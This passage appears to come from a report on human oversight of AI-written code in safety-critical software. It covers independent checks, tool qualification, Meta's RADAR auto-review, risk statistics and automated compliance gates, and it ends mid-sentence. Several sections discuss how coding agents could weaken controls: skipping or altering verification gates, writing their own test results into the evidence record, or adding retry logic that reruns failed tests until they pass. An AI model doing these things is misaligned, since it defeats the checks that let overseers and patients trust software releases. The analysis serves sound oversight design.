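Both experiments gave every author the same specification. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a pipeline whose two checks shared even more. The pipeline compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted how many times they disagreed about whether an object was still in orbit. One check did this count in Python from the source files. The other used a database query language on a graph built from those files. The pipeline would stop if the two counts differed.

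Both checks reported 932 disagreements between the two catalogues, but the best later count was 220. Each check had imported the same list of status codes meaning "gone" and treated every other code as "still in orbit". Some of those other codes only marked the end of one phase of a flight. For example, one catalogue's record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft ended when it docked with another vehicle, while the other catalogue recorded its landing. The pipeline counted this as a disagreement, although both records were correct.

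Rovai then read the documentation and changed the count to 261, which was also wrong. The new version treated every explosion and collision as the end of an object, although the catalogue often lists a surviving piece still in orbit.

People had written that pipeline, so Rovai tested whether models would do better. He showed three Claude models the faulty code and asked them 75 times for a second check. Some requests asked for an independent check, and some prohibited shared code. The new check returned 932 again in 72 cases, and only one of the 75 would have exposed the error. Even when the prompt included the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 attempts repeated the error.

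The test covered one fault and one family of models that couldn't look anything up, but it suggests that asking for independence isn't enough when the model can see the existing answer. Rovai advises listing every definition that two checks share and comparing each one with its original source. For the pump, that means looking up the unit of weight in the hospital's documentation.

### Independence in safety standards

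Aviation required independent checks long before agents wrote code. Authorities in the United States and Europe use DO-178C as guidance for airborne software. It assigns software a level from A to E according to the consequences of a failure, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. Flight control computers are typically at Level A. Level E software has no effect on safety and is exempt from the verification objectives. At higher levels, the developer must meet more objectives, and someone other than the author must verify more of them.

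IEEE 1012, a general standard for software verification, divides verifiers' independence into three parts. Technical independence means the verifiers form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means they decide for themselves what to examine, and financial independence means the development team doesn't control their budget.

Two agents that run on the same model are of doubtful technical independence, even if a company gives them separate accounts, instructions and budgets, because both learned to read specifications from the same training. Nogueira and colleagues found low effectiveness within single models, which gives a rough measure of how much this matters. The same doubt applies when one agent reviews another's change before approval.

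### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers also rely on tools, and a faulty tool can insert a fault or miss one. Qualification is the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for its use in a particular project. In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to do this, with tool qualification levels from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, notes that the testing needed for the strictest levels approaches the testing of Level A software itself. The level depends on how the developer uses the tool:

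| Use of the tool | Example | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software (criterion 1) | A code generator | TQL-1 for Level A software, down to TQL-4 for Level D |
| It checks something, and the developer also skips other work because of the result (criterion 2) | A model-based testing tool that reduces checks on generated code | TQL-4 or TQL-5 |
| It checks something, and the developer relies on it only for that (criterion 3) | A checker for coding rules | TQL-5 |

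A tool doesn't need qualification if its output is verified, manually or otherwise. Rapita Systems' practical rule is that a commercial verification tool needs qualifying when the developer doesn't plan to review its output manually.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses tool confidence levels (TCLs) to determine whether a software tool needs qualification. The developer first considers whether an error in the tool could put a fault into the vehicle's software or let one go undetected. If so, the developer judges how likely the rest of the process is to catch the error. A high likelihood gives TCL1, which requires no qualification. A medium likelihood gives TCL2 and a low likelihood gives TCL3, both of which require qualification.

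Suppose an agent writes code for a car's brakes. The developer could argue for TCL1 if separate engineers derive tests from the safety requirements and those tests would almost certainly catch the agent's errors. That argument is very weak if the only tests are the agent's own, for the reasons given in the pump example.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

To qualify a tool, the developer has to write down what it does and show that it does it. For the strictest level, Hardware AI Review's *Why Hardware Certification Programs Are Starting to Demand AI Tool Qualification* lists documented operational requirements, a development plan, test evidence, and records of versions and problems. Qualifying a conventional tool this way is a lot of work, but its behaviour is documented and repeatable.

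A language model has no comparable description. No one can fully test a requirement that it write correct code for any request. The same prompt may also produce different code on different days, so a successful test shows only that one output was right. A company can reduce this variation by running a fixed copy of the model with fixed settings, but a slightly different request may still produce a different mistake.

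Statistical testing can replace some of the missing description. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes an error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 consecutive tasks without an error, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. Those tasks must resemble the real work, and someone has to know the right answer to each. Because an update may change the model's behaviour, the company would have to repeat the test after each one.

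### What regulators have said about AI in development

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken the clearest position. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if their output is fully and independently verified. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output in a safety-related activity should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This applies the existing logic of tool qualification to AI. EASA doesn't explain how different a second model would have to be from the first to count as independent.

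EASA's more detailed work mostly concerns AI inside aviation systems. Its November 2025 proposal covers machine learning from data and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment a concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027.

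Automotive regulators have said less about development tools. A United Nations working group is preparing a reference document on AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks. The group is discussing a formal version for June 2027, and the proposal to set it up acknowledged that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop vehicles with AI features (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the United States, the Department of Transportation's July policy on AI covers the department's own use of AI and excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop (DOT, 2026).

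Standards bodies may fill part of the gap. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists an aviation standard for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, due at the end of 2026.

### Checking the output with deterministic tools

Under EASA's approach, a manufacturer can leave the model unqualified and verify everything it produces. Some of that verification can come from deterministic tools, which give the same answer every time for the same input. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a code analyser, or a fuzzer that feeds a program unusual inputs until it crashes, checks code against something other than the model's expectations. A fuzzer can detect a crash without knowing what the program was meant to do.

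The AI agent must not be able to skip verification. *Generation and Verification* (2026) makes this point about automotive software, where developers must review every change, trace it to a requirement and check it against coding standards. It proposes a verification tool that developers can run directly. In a delivery pipeline, the same tool can run as a required check that the agent has no permission to alter.

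Each of these tools checks for only a narrow class of problems. In an example from AdaCore, another supplier of such tools, a developer uses a code checker to meet a single DO-178C objective, which is that the source code conforms to the coding standards. The faulty pump code could follow every coding rule and never crash, and still allow the infant twice the permitted dose.

### Machine-checked proof

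A proof can cover the dose itself. The developer first writes the requirement in formal logic, for example:

for every weight w > 0 and every rate r, if r / w > 5, the pump refuses

A person or a model then writes a proof that the code meets this requirement, and a proof checker confirms each step. The proof covers every possible weight and rate, whereas tests cover only a sample. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The developer has to trust the checker, which is deterministic and much smaller than a language model.

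Aviation has had a way to do this since 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, alongside DO-178C and DO-330.

Proof would have worked well against the missile program's main fault. If a formal specification had required the smallest circle around three points, no one could have proved that code using the wrong circle was correct, however many models made the same mistake.

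Mathematical tools also help when there are too many cases for ordinary testing to cover. Brooker (2026) explains in *Project C2* that three machines using a common protocol to agree on one value can exchange messages in more than 90,000 orders, even if no message is lost or repeated. He says even the best models can't diagnose the subtle faults that result. Amazon combined models with automated reasoning and found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects. This is good evidence that the combination finds faults, but it doesn't prove that none remain.

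A proof does not catch a mistake in the requirement it starts from. If the developer defines w as the number in the hospital's record, the faulty pump code satisfies the formula, and the checker will accept a proof of it. But the formula is one line and much easier to review than the code and its tests. Someone who knows that the hospital weighs its patients in pounds could find the mistake there if the definition of w is written next to the formula.

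## Deciding which changes may ship without a person

Even a company that tests its software well has to decide which changes a person must read before they ship. Meta automates that decision for many of its code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges changes that appear safe and sends the rest to human reviewers.

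Meta built RADAR because its reviewers were falling behind. In one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. The changes also roughly doubled in size, and reviewers looked at a shrinking share of them within 24 hours. Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### How RADAR sorts a change

RADAR first identifies who or what wrote the change. Some changes come from deterministic scripts, which make the same edit everywhere, for example to move code to a new version of an interface. Engineers approve the script once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI review. Scripts that use a language model can produce something different each time, so RADAR assesses each change they make.

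Other changes come from runbooks, which are stored prompts that tell Meta's coding agent how to do one kind of task, such as removing code that no longer runs. A runbook qualifies if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected them or undid them after merging. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, so that it can't qualify on a short record. RADAR limits how many changes each runbook can merge per day, and Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

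RADAR then applies eligibility rules. It excludes open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, and code subject to US financial-reporting controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which affects who must approve a change. Human authors must have a suitable role and be on a rota for responding to failures, and interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. Unfinished changes and changes a reviewer has already rejected don't qualify.

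RADAR then compares the change's risk score with a threshold that depends on the source:

| Source of the change | Changes that pass the risk threshold | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved deterministic script | All, because no threshold applies | No |
| Runbook on Meta's approved list | Lowest-risk 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Lowest-risk 5% | Yes |

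Changes written by people face the strictest threshold, perhaps because a runbook repeats one kind of task while a person can make any kind of change. Groups within Meta can set their own thresholds. One group set such a loose threshold for software-written changes that it effectively bypasses the score and relies on the AI reviewer.

The AI reviewer is a language model that reads the code and classifies each edit as safe or risky. Safe edits include formatting, comments, extra logging and the removal of unused code. Risky ones include apparent bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes. The model can accept a change only if it finds no risk signal and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. That rating means little until someone compares it with how the accepted changes turned out. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI author.

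RADAR also counts added tests as safe, although Charoosaei and colleagues found that generated tests can lock in a fault.

Finally, the change must pass deterministic checks, including the automated builds and tests. A software-written change that passes everything merges after a delay, during which a person can reject it. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. A change that fails any step goes to a person.

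### What the risk score measures

The score predates RADAR. Meta used to stop most code changes during busy periods such as the holiday shopping season, and wanted a way to let the safer ones through. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that during one major event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effect on production.

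In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on past changes, labelling each one 1 if it had caused a serious incident and 0 if it hadn't. A new change's risk score is the probability the model assigns to a 1. Meta ranks changes by this score.

The method was tested on 181,052 changes from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused serious incidents. The 10% of changes that the best model rated riskiest included 42.3% of those 305, and the riskiest half included 88.5%.

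Meta's model uses the change's title, the code edits and the test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change. When an agent writes all three, it supplies part of the evidence used to score its own change. The model was trained on past changes, and Abreu and colleagues warn that its performance may decline as development practices shift. The spread of coding agents is a large shift of that kind.

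Configuration changes need separate treatment. Meta says that code changes are the largest source of its incidents and that configuration changes are another large one. In August 2025, its models for configuration risk were at an earlier stage than its risk score for code. An infusion pump's dose limits might well sit in a configuration file, where someone could change a 5 to a 50 without touching any code.

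The score also gives human reviewers little help with the changes it flags. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) highlighted the parts of a change that most influenced the model. When they highlighted two blocks of code per change, about a quarter of the changed lines, the highlights included the cause of the outage 54% of the time. Of 55 pieces of feedback from engineers, 48 were negative. Some engineers complained that the tool highlighted test files or routine code. The sample was small and self-selected, but it suggests that the reviewer of a flagged change may still not know where to look.

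### Harmful changes that look safe

Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 changes would cause one:

| | Changes | Harmful changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a person | 10,000 | 60 | 1 in 167 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 1 in 2,250 |

The score is useful, since a flagged change is 13.5 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. But 40 harmful changes are among the 90,000 that nobody has to read. Reviewers receive the other 60 mixed with 9,940 harmless changes, and they may miss some.

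The 60% catch rate may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues put it at just over 40% for the same share of flagged changes, which would leave almost 60 harmful changes unflagged. If the score flagged half of all changes and caught 88.5% of the harmful ones, as in the 2023 test, about 12 harmful changes would remain among the 50,000 unflagged, but reviewers would have five times as much to read.

Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar score. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 5% of past code changes caused incidents and that its model caught 78.8% of the harmful ones in data from 2024. At those rates, 100,000 changes would include 5,000 harmful ones, and the model would miss 1,060 of them. The researchers had not yet run the model alongside live releases.

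A small risk per change also adds up. If each change has a probability p of causing an incident, and the changes fail independently, the chance of at least one incident in n changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the unflagged changes in the example, p is 40/90,000, or about 0.00044. A team that ships 1,000 of them has a 36% chance of at least one incident, and a team that ships 5,000 has an 89% chance. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day. At that volume, a company that ships low-risk changes unread should expect some of them to cause incidents.

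### RADAR's results

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues reported their results. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

These results are good for a system that removes so much human work. They show that Meta can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way without a high incident rate, but they don't show that human review was unnecessary for those changes. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these changes should cause fewer problems than others with or without human review.

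The 2023 test suggests how much selection can lower the incident rate. The lower-risk half of the changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about one eighth that of the riskier half. Both halves date from before RADAR, when peer review was standard at Meta. RADAR also applies eligibility rules and an AI reviewer that favours edits such as comments and formatting, which rarely break anything. Together, these filters might account for most or all of the remaining difference.

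RADAR's reported rates may also look low because they divide reverts and incidents by all the changes it reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If all those reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, its rates per merged change would be about 1.6 times as high. Its incident rate would then be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes, and its revert rate would be just over half the rate for other changes.

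According to a footnote, domain experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have detected none of them, though the wording is unclear. The experts also already knew that the changes had caused incidents, so they could only guess what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand.

Meta also relaxed one of its thresholds, from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased automation without making the system less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the adjustment, but give no approval rate from before it. Their revert and incident rates combine both periods, so a rise after the adjustment might not be visible.

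RADAR reportedly reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, and the rules changed during the rollout. Engineers can fix a fault without recording an incident, or blame the wrong change when several merge at about the same time. The study also covers a single company with extensive automated testing and gradual releases, which both protect users from bad changes that RADAR lets through.

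### A trial that could isolate the effect of review

Meta could measure what human review adds by taking changes that RADAR would approve, sending a random half to people anyway, and comparing the two groups. Because the split would be random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) reports a similar experiment at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. About half, chosen at random, got an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. Developers abandoned 13% more changes in that group than in the other, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, while processing time was only 0.45% longer.

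The trial shows that Meta can randomise review without slowing its developers much, but it measured comments and risk scores, not incidents. A lower score could mean that the author removed a fault or rewrote the change in a way the model happened to rate as safer.

A trial on low-risk changes would need to be much larger. Liu and colleagues say that about two changes in a thousand cause outages. One fiftieth of that is 4 in 100,000. Meta would need roughly 600,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that removing review had doubled this rate. People would have to read every change in one of those groups, which is the work RADAR is meant to save. A trial that measured reverts would need fewer changes, because reverts are more common.

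### What a clean record can establish

A company that can't run such a trial may point to its record instead. The formula for at least one failure also shows how much a clean record proves. If each change fails with probability p, the chance that n changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

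For a small p, the solution is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a company that ships n changes without a failure can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n changes would be less than 5%.

| Changes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
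| 331,720 | About 1 in 110,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The third row uses the number of changes RADAR had merged. Even if none of them had failed, the record would support claiming a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 110,000.

The rule also assumes that the changes are independent and that future changes will resemble past ones. A thousand deletions of unused code are much the same easy task repeated, so they provide almost no evidence about an agent's changes to a dose calculation.

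Statisticians who assess nuclear safety systems have studied this problem in detail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming tests are independent can make reliability claims "extremely optimistic". Software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. One reason, given in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), is that all the test inputs may have been easy. More tests of the same kind may not rule this out, so an assessor needs other evidence.

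### Why a website's record doesn't transfer to aircraft or pumps

Regulators express aircraft safety targets as failures per flight hour, whereas RADAR's results are incidents per change, so the two can't be compared directly, but the amount of evidence each requires can be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, on showing that aircraft systems are safe. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopaedia article on that guidance, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

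Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion flight hours from experience would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, by the rule of three. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 34 years to accumulate those hours, all on the same version of the software. A pipeline that releases weekly would replace that version long before then.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

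Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because each remaining fault tends to be rarer and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that restarting the count from zero after repairing a fault is less cautious than keeping the earlier failure in the record and assuming that the repair made the software no more reliable. Restarting discards evidence that the software was faulty, and resetting an agent's record after every repair in a delivery pipeline is the same mistake.

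Testing is more practical for software that acts rarely and runs quickly in simulation. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day could reach their target in about 1.3 years of testing, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A pump's dose check might qualify, because it runs only when a nurse enters or changes a setting. The manufacturer could simulate millions of entries, but it would need the correct answer for each one, and the entries would have to include the mistakes that nurses make.

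Experience on the ward is a much slower test. Suppose the fault in the pump's dose check, where a corrected weight doesn't trigger a new calculation, matters in 1 of every 50,000 infusions. A hospital would have an 82% chance of completing 10,000 infusions without encountering it. To show that fewer than one infusion in 10 million leads to an overdose, the manufacturer would need 30 million infusions without an overdose. Someone would also have to recognise every overdose and trace it to the pump, which is harder than noticing that a website has stopped working.

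Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability. Aviation deals with this limit through DO-178C, which governs how developers build and check the software. An agent's good record elsewhere can't replace that work because it is far too short to support a claim of high reliability.

### Sorting changes by their consequences

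Meta's risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. A regulated company also needs to consider how bad the incident could be. Changing a pump's dose limit from 5 to 50 adds only one character, and a score trained on website incidents might rate it as safe.

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes a scheme called GAIE that sorts coding tasks mainly by consequence. It considers whether the code affects a function that a regulator reserves for human oversight, how close the code is to customers, whether the company can undo the change without harming them, and how sensitive the data is. The examples come from an imaginary bank:

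| Tier | Typical task | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change the threshold for approving loans | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then approves the release |
| 2 | Change the transfer screen in the mobile app | Approves the release after the agent has written and tested the code |
| 3 | Add a field to an internal log | Responds if monitoring finds a problem |

RADAR includes some rules of this kind, such as its exclusion of financial-reporting code, but GAIE makes them the main basis for the decision. A pump manufacturer, for example, could combine the approaches by requiring a person to review every change that might affect a dose, whatever its risk score, and using a score to sort the rest.

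Kang describes GAIE as fail-safe, meaning that a task should get stricter oversight when its classification is uncertain. The published procedure doesn't always do this, because it assigns tasks that directly affect customers to Tier 2 before checking whether the classification is reliable. If it is unclear whether such a task affects loan approval, the task gets Tier 2 oversight instead of the stricter Tier 1 oversight that the fail-safe rule would require.

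The order of the checks causes another problem. An internal task goes to Tier 1 if a regulated function depends directly on it, but a customer-facing task with the same dependency stops at Tier 2, so it gets less oversight even though it is riskier. Kang's short proof that this can't happen doesn't hold for the procedure as written. Running the confidence and dependency checks before the Tier 2 rules would fix both problems.

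GAIE may also understate the risk of changes to the pipeline itself. Kang puts adding retry logic to a delivery pipeline in Tier 3, which requires no human approval, because the pipeline is an internal tool. If the new logic reruns failed tests until they pass, it weakens a gate for every later release, including releases of loan-approval code. A company that adopts the scheme should treat any change to a gate as at least as sensitive as the most sensitive code that passes through it.

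The paper estimates that GAIE would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unsupervised agents, with a central estimate of 91%. These figures come from a model and not from a trial. Kang assumed how tasks would divide between the tiers and how much each tier would slow them down, then took a weighted average:

0.70 × 98% + 0.20 × 85% + 0.10 × 55% ≈ 91%

The calculation also slightly overstates the overall speed because it averages the speeds of the tasks. A task that runs at 55% of full speed takes almost twice as long, and the average gives that extra time too little weight. Adding up the time for the same mix of tasks gives about 88% of full speed. The assumptions are a larger source of uncertainty, since a bank with more regulated code than Kang's example would lose more speed.

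A type of task can also move to a less strict tier if it has at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance team. Twenty clean deployments rule out only failure rates above about 15%, so the compliance team would need much better evidence before letting an agent release such changes alone.

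## Turning compliance rules into automatic checks

A change that ships without a reviewer still has to meet the same compliance rules as any other. Traditionally, a quality manager checked the evidence for each release by hand, but nobody can do that for thousands of changes a day. Companies therefore write some of the rules as programs that the pipeline runs on every release, an approach called policy as code.

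### From a written rule to a gate

Someone first translates a written requirement into a rule a computer can evaluate. Before each release, the pipeline collects facts about it, such as which files changed and which tests passed. A program called a policy engine applies the rule to those facts and returns "allow" or "deny". The pipeline then stores the decision, the facts and the version of the rule, so an auditor can later work out why the release went ahead.

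Suppose the pump manufacturer's procedure states that no release may proceed unless every safety requirement it touches has a passing test linked to the exact build. In pseudocode, the rule might look like this:

```
affected = safety requirements linked to the code this release changes

for each requirement in affected:
    if there is no test result where
           result.requirement = requirement
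       and result.outcome     = pass
       and result.build_hash  = release.build_hash:
           return DENY, "no passing test for", requirement

return ALLOW
```

The build hash is the content hash of the file the pump will run. The release changes the dose check, which the manufacturer has linked to a requirement that the pump recheck the dose whenever the weight changes. The test for that requirement passes on Monday. On Tuesday, the developer rewords a log message and rebuilds the software, which changes the hash. Monday's result no longer counts, so the engine denies the release until the test passes on the new file. A quality manager reading Monday's test report could easily miss that the file has changed since the test.

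The engine is deterministic, unlike a language model asked whether a release complies. An agent can draft the rule, but someone who understands the requirement should review it, because a mistake in it would affect every later release. The record of facts that the engine checks also needs protection, because if an agent can write its own test results into it, an approval shows only that the agent reported a pass.

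### What a machine can and cannot decide

A computer can fully check some requirements, such as that a scan ran or that a digital signature is valid. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* call for an automatic export of each product's software bill of materials, a list of its components. A pipeline can confirm that the list exists and belongs to the build being released, and block the release if either check fails.

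For other requirements, a machine can only supply evidence. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers turn a goal such as not hitting pedestrians into measurable criteria. A pipeline can confirm that every criterion has a passing test, but an engineer has to judge whether the criteria are adequate, for instance whether they cover someone pushing a bicycle across an unlit road.

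Some requirements leave a judgement to an authorised person. Once the pump rechecks the dose after every weight change, it will refuse more doses. Some refusals will follow a typing mistake and delay a drug that a patient urgently needs. The manufacturer has to decide whether this residual risk, the risk left after all the safety measures, is acceptable. A model could estimate how often such delays would happen, but only the authorised person can accept the risk. The pipeline can check that this person's signature refers to this build and the current risk analysis, but not whether they read the analysis.

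A single sentence may mix requirements that a program can check with ones that need human judgement. In *Key Security Indicators* (2026), FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, wants providers, "wherever reasonable", to change their systems by redeploying version-controlled files instead of editing live machines. A program can count the direct edits, but someone has to judge whether each was reasonable. FedRAMP likewise tells assessors that some findings come from measurement and others need technical judgement.

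When a requirement is hard to automate, teams may be tempted to check something related but easier. For example, a pipeline can confirm that a hazard analysis exists, but the rule requires the analysis to be adequate.

### Continuous authorisation in the US military

Before a US military system goes into use, an official has to accept its cybersecurity risk by signing an authorisation to operate. FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025) describes the older authorisations as temporary. A Department of Defense memo (2022) set out a continuous version, which has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system maintains the required level of risk. The original authorisation stays in place, but the rules for renewing it change so that a team can keep releasing updates within agreed risk limits.

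To qualify, a team needs a current authorisation with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". The Department of Defense then assesses its platform, processes and people. The platform must collect evidence automatically, raise an alert when a measurement crosses an approved threshold, and shut down compromised software. The team must explain what opens and closes each gate, and either demonstrate the gate or provide screenshots of its output. Plenty of manual work remains, including code reviews and a yearly penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in.

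The department's chief information security officer grants the continuous authorisation. If monitoring finds a problem outside the agreed thresholds, security staff can start a review, and the officer decides whether to revoke the authorisation. After a revocation, the system can return to its original authorisation if the official who approved it agrees.

The officer's approval therefore covers the factory that makes the releases, and nobody at that level approves individual releases. This makes releases faster, but one weakened gate undermines the basis for the approval. The approval also concerns security, not safety in general, so a navigation update with no known vulnerabilities could pass every security gate and still plot the wrong course.

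Progress has been slow. Nearly four years after the memo, experts told FedTech that much remained to be done. *Outpaced*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, attributes delays in US authorisations to legal authorities, competing incentives and governance structures, and automating the evidence does not change any of these.

### The military's guidance on AI agents

The department, now also called the Department of War, has separate guidance for software teams that use agents. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* sets six levels of autonomy, which a team chooses for each task:

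| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice |
| 1 | Draft code or plans for a person to apply |
| 2 | Propose a specific change with a test plan |
| 3 | Run commands in a confined environment |
| 4 | Open a request to merge a change, but not merge it |
| 5 | Merge and deploy alone |

The guidance recommends Levels 1 and 2 for general use. It advises most teams against Level 5, which requires executive authorisation. It allows at most Level 4 for production deployment, and a person must authorise the change. A team with a continuous authorisation may be able to ship an update without a new security approval, but if an agent wrote the update, a person should still approve the merge.

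Whoever approves the agent's work is accountable for it. On projects with contractors, the guidance places accountability with government officials such as contracting officers and programme managers, not with the contractor's individual developer. It also warns that reviewers who can't keep up with the agents provide "compliance theater", and calls for teams to track how much output each reviewer has to check. The guidance is still under revision. In August 2026, the Pentagon's chief information officer also signed "Accelerated Mission Software", guidance on AI-assisted development, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

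### FedRAMP 20x

Cloud providers that wanted to sell to the US government used to have to assemble hundreds or thousands of pages of documentation and find an agency to sponsor them, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). FedRAMP 20x removes the sponsor requirement and replaces most of the written narrative with measurements. Providers report on security indicators, including whether they automate the testing of changes throughout deployment.

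The results go into a record that the provider keeps up to date. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires the provider to supply its explanations for each rule both as readable text and as JSON, a structured format that programs can process. Certification has four classes, A to D. Class B requires summaries of each measurement over the past 30 days and, where available, the past year. Class C, which resembles the old "moderate" level, also requires daily figures for up to a year.

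Not everything has to be automatic. The second pilot required automated validation for at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS. Schellman, a firm that assesses providers, says producing the structured documents is the biggest bottleneck for most companies converting from the older process.

Even with automatic checks, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires a yearly independent assessment for Classes B to D. If a provider claims in its documents that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor checks that the firewall has the right settings and actually blocks that traffic. Assessors must inspect security measures directly, including the code where appropriate, and may not simply review screenshots. This is stricter than the military criteria, which allow screenshots of a gate's output as evidence.

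Several steps still need sign-off. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service. If the provider doesn't follow a rule, a senior official must accept the reason. FedRAMP's rules (2026) also require each agency to complete its own authorisation to operate before using a certified service. The automation saves the agency from gathering the evidence again, but the agency still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

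FedRAMP has also published its own rules in machine-readable form, and only that version is authoritative, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A program can use these rules to check that an assessment is due every year, but it still can't determine what "wherever reasonable" means.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) states that the programme left its pilot stage in June 2026 and that its new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity recently earned the first full Class C certification under these rules. Seven products had full Class A certifications, and nearly 100 had begun the process. These figures show that companies want the certificates, but it is too early to know whether certified services suffer fewer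 breaches.

### Where automotive engineers accept automation

Neither programme deals with the kind of safety judgement that a carmaker has to make. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied those judgements for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed twelve industry professionals about ISO/PAS 8800. They then rated how far AI tools could automate the work under five of its clauses, and six interviewees evaluated the ratings. The final version was:

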